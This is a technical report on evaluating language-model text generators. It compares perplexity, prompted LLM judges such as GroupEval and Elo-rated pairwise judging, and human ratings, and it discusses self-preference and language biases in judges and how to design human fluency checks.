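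On the natural controversial pairs, GPT-2 predicted people's choices significantly better than every other model except RoBERTa. On the synthetic ones, GPT-2 was the only model that did not fall significantly short of the highest accuracy possible given how much people disagreed with one another. The weakest models did worse than chance. So in this experiment, a left-to-right judge predicted people's choices at least as well as judges that use context on both sides. But people wrote all the natural sentences, so the experiment couldn't test for a bias against parallel generators.

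Another part of the study looked for errors that the models share. Participants chose between a natural sentence and a synthetic one derived from it, to which a model had assigned at least as high a probability. They usually preferred the natural sentence, so every model, including GPT-2, did worse than chance on these pairs. This is partly because the pairs came from a search for a model's mistakes, which will find some in any imperfect model. The results show that all nine models make such errors, but not how often the errors matter in ordinary text.

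A researcher could use the same method to test whether autoregressive judges favour text from autoregressive models. Each pair would contain a passage from an autoregressive model and one of the same length from a diffusion model, chosen so that a left-to-right judge and a masked judge rank their fluency in opposite orders. Readers who don't know the passages' sources would then choose the more fluent one. If they agreed with the masked judge mainly when it rated the diffusion model's passage higher, the left-to-right judge would be biased towards autoregressive text.

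Golan and colleagues asked participants which sentence they were more likely to encounter. That wording suits a comparison with probabilities, but it mixes fluency with how common the sentence's topic is. The researcher should also include randomly chosen pairs on which the judges agree. Without them, the experiment would show which judge is better where they differ, but not which errors they share.

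## Using prompted judges and human ratings as a check

A researcher can also use a prompted judge, which is a language model given written instructions to rate texts or choose the better written of two. Generative perplexity uses a language model in place of a reader and probability in place of quality. Franca and Tong argue that a prompted judge removes the second substitution, because the model still replaces the reader but is asked about quality directly.

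A prompted judge's answer could still depend on how familiar the text is. Prompted judges are trained on much the same web text as GPT-2 and Qwen, so a judge that gives higher ratings to text it can predict easily would repeat the biases of perplexity.

### Rating texts in groups

Amin and colleagues designed a procedure called GroupEval, in which a prompted judge reads eight texts from one generator at a time. The default judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It receives the texts in random order, without the name of the generator or any automatic scores, and rejects those that are empty, corrupted or unreadable. Each remaining text gets 0, 1 or 2 points for readability, coherence, substance and freedom from repetition. A program converts each text's points to a quality score from 0 to 10, then averages the scores over all eight texts, counting rejected texts as zero.

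The judge also sorts the usable texts by content. Two texts belong together if they differ only in wording or in the names they mention, and apart if they differ in topic, purpose, genre or structure. If *V* of the *n* texts are usable, and a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of the usable ones is in category *k*, the diversity score is

$$\text{diversity} = 10 \times \frac{V}{n} \times \frac{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln n}$$

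A set of eight usable texts scores 10 if each has different content, 3.3 if four have one content and four have another, and 1.8 if seven have the same content and one differs. A set of four different usable texts and four unusable ones also scores 3.3. A generator that alternates between two documents therefore can't score above 3.3, even though it could have the best possible combination of perplexity and unigram entropy.

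A group of eight texts is too small to show how many topics a generator can write about. If a generator covered only 1,000 topics, all equally often, about 97% of its groups would have eight different topics and get the maximum score. The diversity score can detect severe repetition between texts, but it can't distinguish a generator with a thousand topics from one with a million.

### A perplexity lead without a quality lead

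The most informative use of GroupEval so far is on the texts from MDLM and DiDi-Instruct that GPT-2 Large and Qwen3 had scored, where DiDi-Instruct's perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower. Amin and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b the same texts, 40 from each model at each combination of settings:

| Steps | Sampling | Quality: MDLM / DiDi-Instruct | Difference (95% interval) | Diversity: MDLM / DiDi-Instruct |
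|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Standard | 3.77 / 3.77 | 0.00 (-1.03 to 1.02) | 6.88 / 4.27 |
| 16 | Sharpened | 4.34 / 3.16 | 1.19 (0.41 to 1.99) | 6.61 / 1.96 |
| 64 | Standard | 4.30 / 4.09 | 0.20 (-0.85 to 1.21) | 8.02 / 5.27 |
| 64 | Sharpened | 4.64 / 4.23 | 0.41 (-0.26 to 1.12) | 9.24 / 7.45 |
| 256 | Standard | 5.70 / 4.20 | 1.50 (0.39 to 2.65) | 8.70 / 6.59 |
| 256 | Sharpened | 5.41 / 4.69 | 0.72 (-0.21 to 1.64) | 9.27 / 6.23 |
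| 1,024 | Standard | 5.09 / 4.33 | 0.77 (-0.25 to 1.73) | 7.85 / 5.24 |
| 1,024 | Sharpened | 5.53 / 4.47 | 1.06 (-0.07 to 2.22) | 9.30 / 7.08 |

DiDi-Instruct does not lead in quality anywhere in the table. Whether MDLM writes better is less clear, because only two of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals also don't account for how differently another judge might rate the same texts.

Two other judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, rated texts from both models with the same rubric, though in separate runs. Their published averages are higher for MDLM in 14 of 16 comparisons. Both exceptions are at 16 steps with standard sampling, where Terra gave DiDi-Instruct 2.53 and MDLM 1.00. DiDi-Instruct was distilled to generate text in few steps, so it may have a real advantage there that gpt-oss-120b's ratings did not show.

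Perplexity was much more useful for comparing settings of one generator than for comparing generators. Across settings with at least 16 steps, the rank correlation between the quality score and log perplexity under Qwen3 was -0.74 for MDLM and -0.93 for DiDi-Instruct, so settings with lower perplexity tended to have higher quality scores. With the two generators pooled, the correlation was only -0.18. A researcher could reasonably have used perplexity to choose MDLM's temperature, but not to choose between MDLM and DiDi-Instruct.

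Lower perplexity did not always come with higher ratings, even when the generator was the same. The sharpened settings improved MDLM's quality score under all five of Amin and colleagues' judges at every step count from 16 up. The same settings roughly halved DiDi-Instruct's perplexity, but its scores from gpt-oss-120b and Terra did not clearly improve, and Luna scored the standard settings higher.

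Scores from different judges are not interchangeable. A Qwen model gave MDLM's sharpened output at four steps a score of 4.72, while Terra gave the same texts 0.00. The judges agreed more on the ranking of settings, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 for quality and 0.48 to 0.90 for diversity.

Amin and colleagues also had gpt-oss-120b rate solutions to mathematics and programming problems without seeing the answers or tests. It rated a randomly chosen correct solution higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 91% of the time in mathematics and 96% in programming. This shows that the judge can recognise correct solutions, but not that its ratings of open-ended prose match readers' ratings. No human ratings of the prose exist yet.

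### Pairwise ratings by four models and nine people

Franca and Tong collected ratings from humans and from four prompted judges: Nemotron 3 Ultra, DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 Nano and MiniMax-M3. Each judge compared two full-length texts from different sources and answered that the left was better, the right was better, both were good, or both were bad. They showed each judge every pair in both orders because language models sometimes favour whichever text comes first.

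The researchers converted the choices to Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every source starts at 1,500 points. If A has *R<sub>A</sub>* points and B has *R<sub>B</sub>*, the expected share of wins for A is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After each comparison, A gains 32 × (*s* − *E*) points and B loses the same number, where *s* is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. A judge that declares many ties therefore leaves most ratings close to 1,500. MiniMax-M3 declared a tie in 93% of comparisons, nearly always because it judged both texts to be bad, and its ratings spanned only 230 points. It ranked random common words third out of 21 sources and the autoregressive baseline twentieth. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano declared ties in 58% of their comparisons, and Nemotron in 22%.

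Every judge except MiniMax-M3 rated all four nonsense samplers below every trained model. This is the clearest advantage of prompted judges over perplexity.

For the human ratings, nine people compared the first 35 words of texts from the 12 trained generators and from human writers. They chose the more fluent, natural and coherent opening, or skipped the pair if they couldn't decide. This produced 300 usable comparisons. Here are some of the results:

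| Source | Perplexity (GPT-2 Large) | Nemotron's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 1817 | 1628 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 2026 | 1594 |
| Human text | 17.1 | 2553 | 1555 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 1527 | 1552 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 1681 | 1511 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 1691 | 1459 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 1505 | 1406 |
| SEDD | 110.0 | 1477 | 1349 |

Across the 12 trained generators, Nemotron's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, the highest of the four judges. Franca and Tong conclude that judges like Nemotron can stand in for readers when rating individual texts. But their published figures also give a rank correlation of 0.66 between perplexity and the human ratings, so for trained models the human study provides no reason to choose Nemotron over perplexity. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other, and both ranked CoBit-M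 much too high. Nemotron placed it third and perplexity placed it first, while people placed it ninth.

### What 300 comparisons can show

The 300 comparisons had to cover 78 pairs of sources, or about four per pair. If two generators are equally good, one of them will still win all four comparisons one time in eight.

Each source was in 41 to 49 comparisons, enough to show large differences. With 46 comparisons, a generator with a true win rate of 50% will usually win between 36% and 64% of them. In Elo ratings, an expected share of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 points. Ten of the 12 trained generators are within 100 points of the starting value, so only ELF-M and SEDD clearly differ from the average. Franca and Tong likewise treat the ratings as broad tiers rather than an exact order.

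The correlation of 0.67 is also imprecise. With only 12 generators, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.90. Two judges with correlations of 0.67 and 0.5 could easily rank in the opposite order in another study.

Human text came third in the human ratings, which suggests that the 35-word openings people read were too short to reveal what makes the models' texts worse. An opening of that length can't show that a passage starts again halfway through or that a story later becomes incoherent. The prompted judges read up to 1,024 tokens, so part of their disagreement with people may come from reading different material.

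### Do prompted judges prefer predictable text?

Better texts are often more predictable, so a correlation between a judge's ratings and perplexity doesn't prove that the judge is biased. Studies of this bias need a separate measure of quality. Most of them concern self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, because a model's own text is usually predictable to it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025, first posted in 2024) used human votes as the measure of quality. They took 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots, and had eight of the chatbots judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This 52-percentage-point difference was the largest self-preference in the study.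 It may be an overestimate, because people chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, and most other people might have preferred its answer in some of the remaining 278 too.

To test the role of predictability, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by how much the judge's perplexity differed between the two answers. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and people chose a given answer. If low perplexity were only a sign of quality, judges and people should have favoured it equally, but four of the six judges in this analysis favoured it more than people did. For most judges, the pattern was much the same whether or not they had written one of the answers, which suggests that predictability matters more than authorship.

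This is good evidence that some prompted judges favour predictable text, but weaker evidence that this bias causes self-preference. The analysis excluded GPT-4 because its perplexities were unavailable. One of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low perplexity more than people did and assigned lower perplexity to its own answers than to others', yet it slightly underrated its own answers. Length could also have contributed, since longer answers tend to have lower perplexity and prompted judges often favour them.

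### Self-preference at matched perplexity

Human votes are subjective, but a program can check some properties of a text exactly. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria such as "no commas" and whether a piece of code passes a test. They had 12 models judge one another's outputs against each criterion, then looked only at criteria that an output had failed. The measure of self-preference is

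$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the judge's own failures that it passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, most judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. That ratio comes from a small number of errors, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, but when the researchers compared only outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in most groups.

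For nine open models, Pombal and colleagues could also measure perplexity. They divided the outputs into quarters by perplexity under each judge, then compared the judge's own outputs with other models' outputs in the same quarter. If predictability caused all of the self-preference, the ratio should have been 1. In the lowest-perplexity quarter, it was 1.48 for the programming tests and 1.03 for medical advice. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios.

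On the programming tests, therefore, something besides perplexity seems to matter. Self-recognition may be part of the explanation, since the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those that it didn't. But a quarter of all outputs covers a wide range of perplexities, and a judge's own outputs could be concentrated at the low end of that range. Matching each output with one of nearly equal perplexity would be a stricter test. The result for medical advice leaves little self-preference to explain, although the standard of quality there was a majority vote of five models, not a program.

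### Self-preference and hard questions

A judge that can't answer a question may also fail to recognise the right answer. It would then sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance, which would look like self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

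The results for Qwen2.5-72B show how the control works. On mathematics questions it had got wrong, the model compared its own answer with a correct one and gave its own an average probability of 54.1%. When another model's wrong answer replaced its own, the average was 34.1%. Only the difference of 20 percentage points counts as self-preference. For Llama 3.1-8B, the difference was -4.7 points, so it favoured other models' wrong answers slightly more than its own.

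Across nine datasets, the control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 89.6%. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this reduction to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions. The average is taken over separate experiments, some with reductions above 100% because the remaining preference was negative. But Gemma-2-9B kept more than half of its original 43.5% self-preference on one set of open-ended questions, and about half of all the experiments still showed significant self-preference.

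The control also provides no evidence against a preference for predictable text. If a judge favours predictable answers regardless of who wrote them, another model's wrong answer can benefit too, and subtracting the two probabilities removes that shared benefit. The 89.6% could therefore include some of the effect that Wataoka and colleagues describe.

In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five judges from different families lowered GPT-5's ratio on the programming tests from 20 to 4. The vote did not remove every error. When every generator had failed a test, a judge could err only by passing an output, and the five judges wrongly passed the same outputs more often than chance would predict.

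### Preference between languages

Prompted judges can also favour one language over another. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on multiple-choice questions in English and professional translations into 14 other languages. Each judge chose between a correct answer in English and an incorrect one in another language, such as Chinese, and then between the same two answers with the languages swapped. If a judge were right 90% of the time when the correct answer was in English and 70% when it was in Chinese, the difference of 20 percentage points would measure its preference for English. The content of the answers stays the same, so quality can't explain the difference.

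The judges mostly favoured English answers when the question was in English, but they differed when it was in another language. Aya-Expanse-32B almost always favoured English answers, while M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for multilingual use, almost always favoured answers in the language of the question.

Perplexity explained only part of this preference for English. For M-Prometheus-14B, the difference in log perplexity between a Chinese and an English answer correlated with the judge's preference at about -0.3 to -0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. A preference for English remained when the difference in perplexity was the same.

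However, the judge's tokeniser may split Chinese and English into pieces of very different sizes, so equal perplexity doesn't guarantee equal familiarity. This mismatch could explain some of the remaining preference. Comparing the total surprisal of the two translations would avoid it, but the result would still depend on how well the judge models each language.

When both answers were in the same language, the judges did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where some performed close to chance. Prompted judges are therefore least reliable in the languages where likelihood scores most need checking.

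These studies mostly measure correctness or helpfulness, so they don't show how much predictability affects fluency ratings. A direct test would use pairs of passages that readers consider equally fluent but differ in perplexity. A judge that chose the more predictable passage much more than half the time would be biased.

### Running a human check

A human check starts with a specific claim, such as "readers find generator A's text more fluent than generator B's". The researcher shows readers one randomly drawn text from each generator, without naming the sources. Which text appears on the left should also be random. Formatting can reveal the source, so both texts need the same capitalisation, spacing and document markers.

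The two texts in a pair should also be the same length. Cutting both at the end of a sentence, after about 150 words, gives readers more to judge than a 35-word opening. If the researcher suspects that a generator repeats long passages, readers need the whole text, or excerpts from its beginning and end. Readers can't tell from pairs that a generator keeps writing the same text, so the researcher could separately show them eight texts from one generator and ask how many are really different.

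The readers should know the language variety well. Someone unfamiliar with Irish English may mark "She is after eating her dinner" as a mistake. Few people can judge fluency equally well in two varieties, so a researcher comparing writers of different varieties can have readers of each variety rate texts in that variety against edited versions with known errors.

A question such as "Which text reads more naturally?" should be separate from questions about truth, interest or plausibility. Readers should have a "no difference" option, and the report should include how often they chose it. Leaving those answers out makes a preference look stronger than it is. A few pairs with scrambled text will show whether readers are paying attention.

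The number of comparisons depends on the size of the difference. Suppose readers choose the better generator with probability *p*. For an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level, the number of independent comparisons is approximately

$$n \approx \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| Share of choices for the better generator | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
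| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

A researcher would need about 15,000 comparisons to detect a 60% preference in each of the 78 pairs in Franca and Tong's study. Deciding in advance which two or three pairs matter for the claim would require far fewer comparisons.

Careless or uncertain readers increase the number of comparisons needed. If a third of the answers are random, a true preference of 65% appears as 60%, and the number needed rises from about 85 to 190. Having several people read some of the same pairs shows how much they agree. But ten ratings of one pair are not ten independent comparisons of the generators, because they all depend on the same two texts. It is better to use a new pair of texts for most comparisons and to calculate the uncertainty by resampling both texts and readers.
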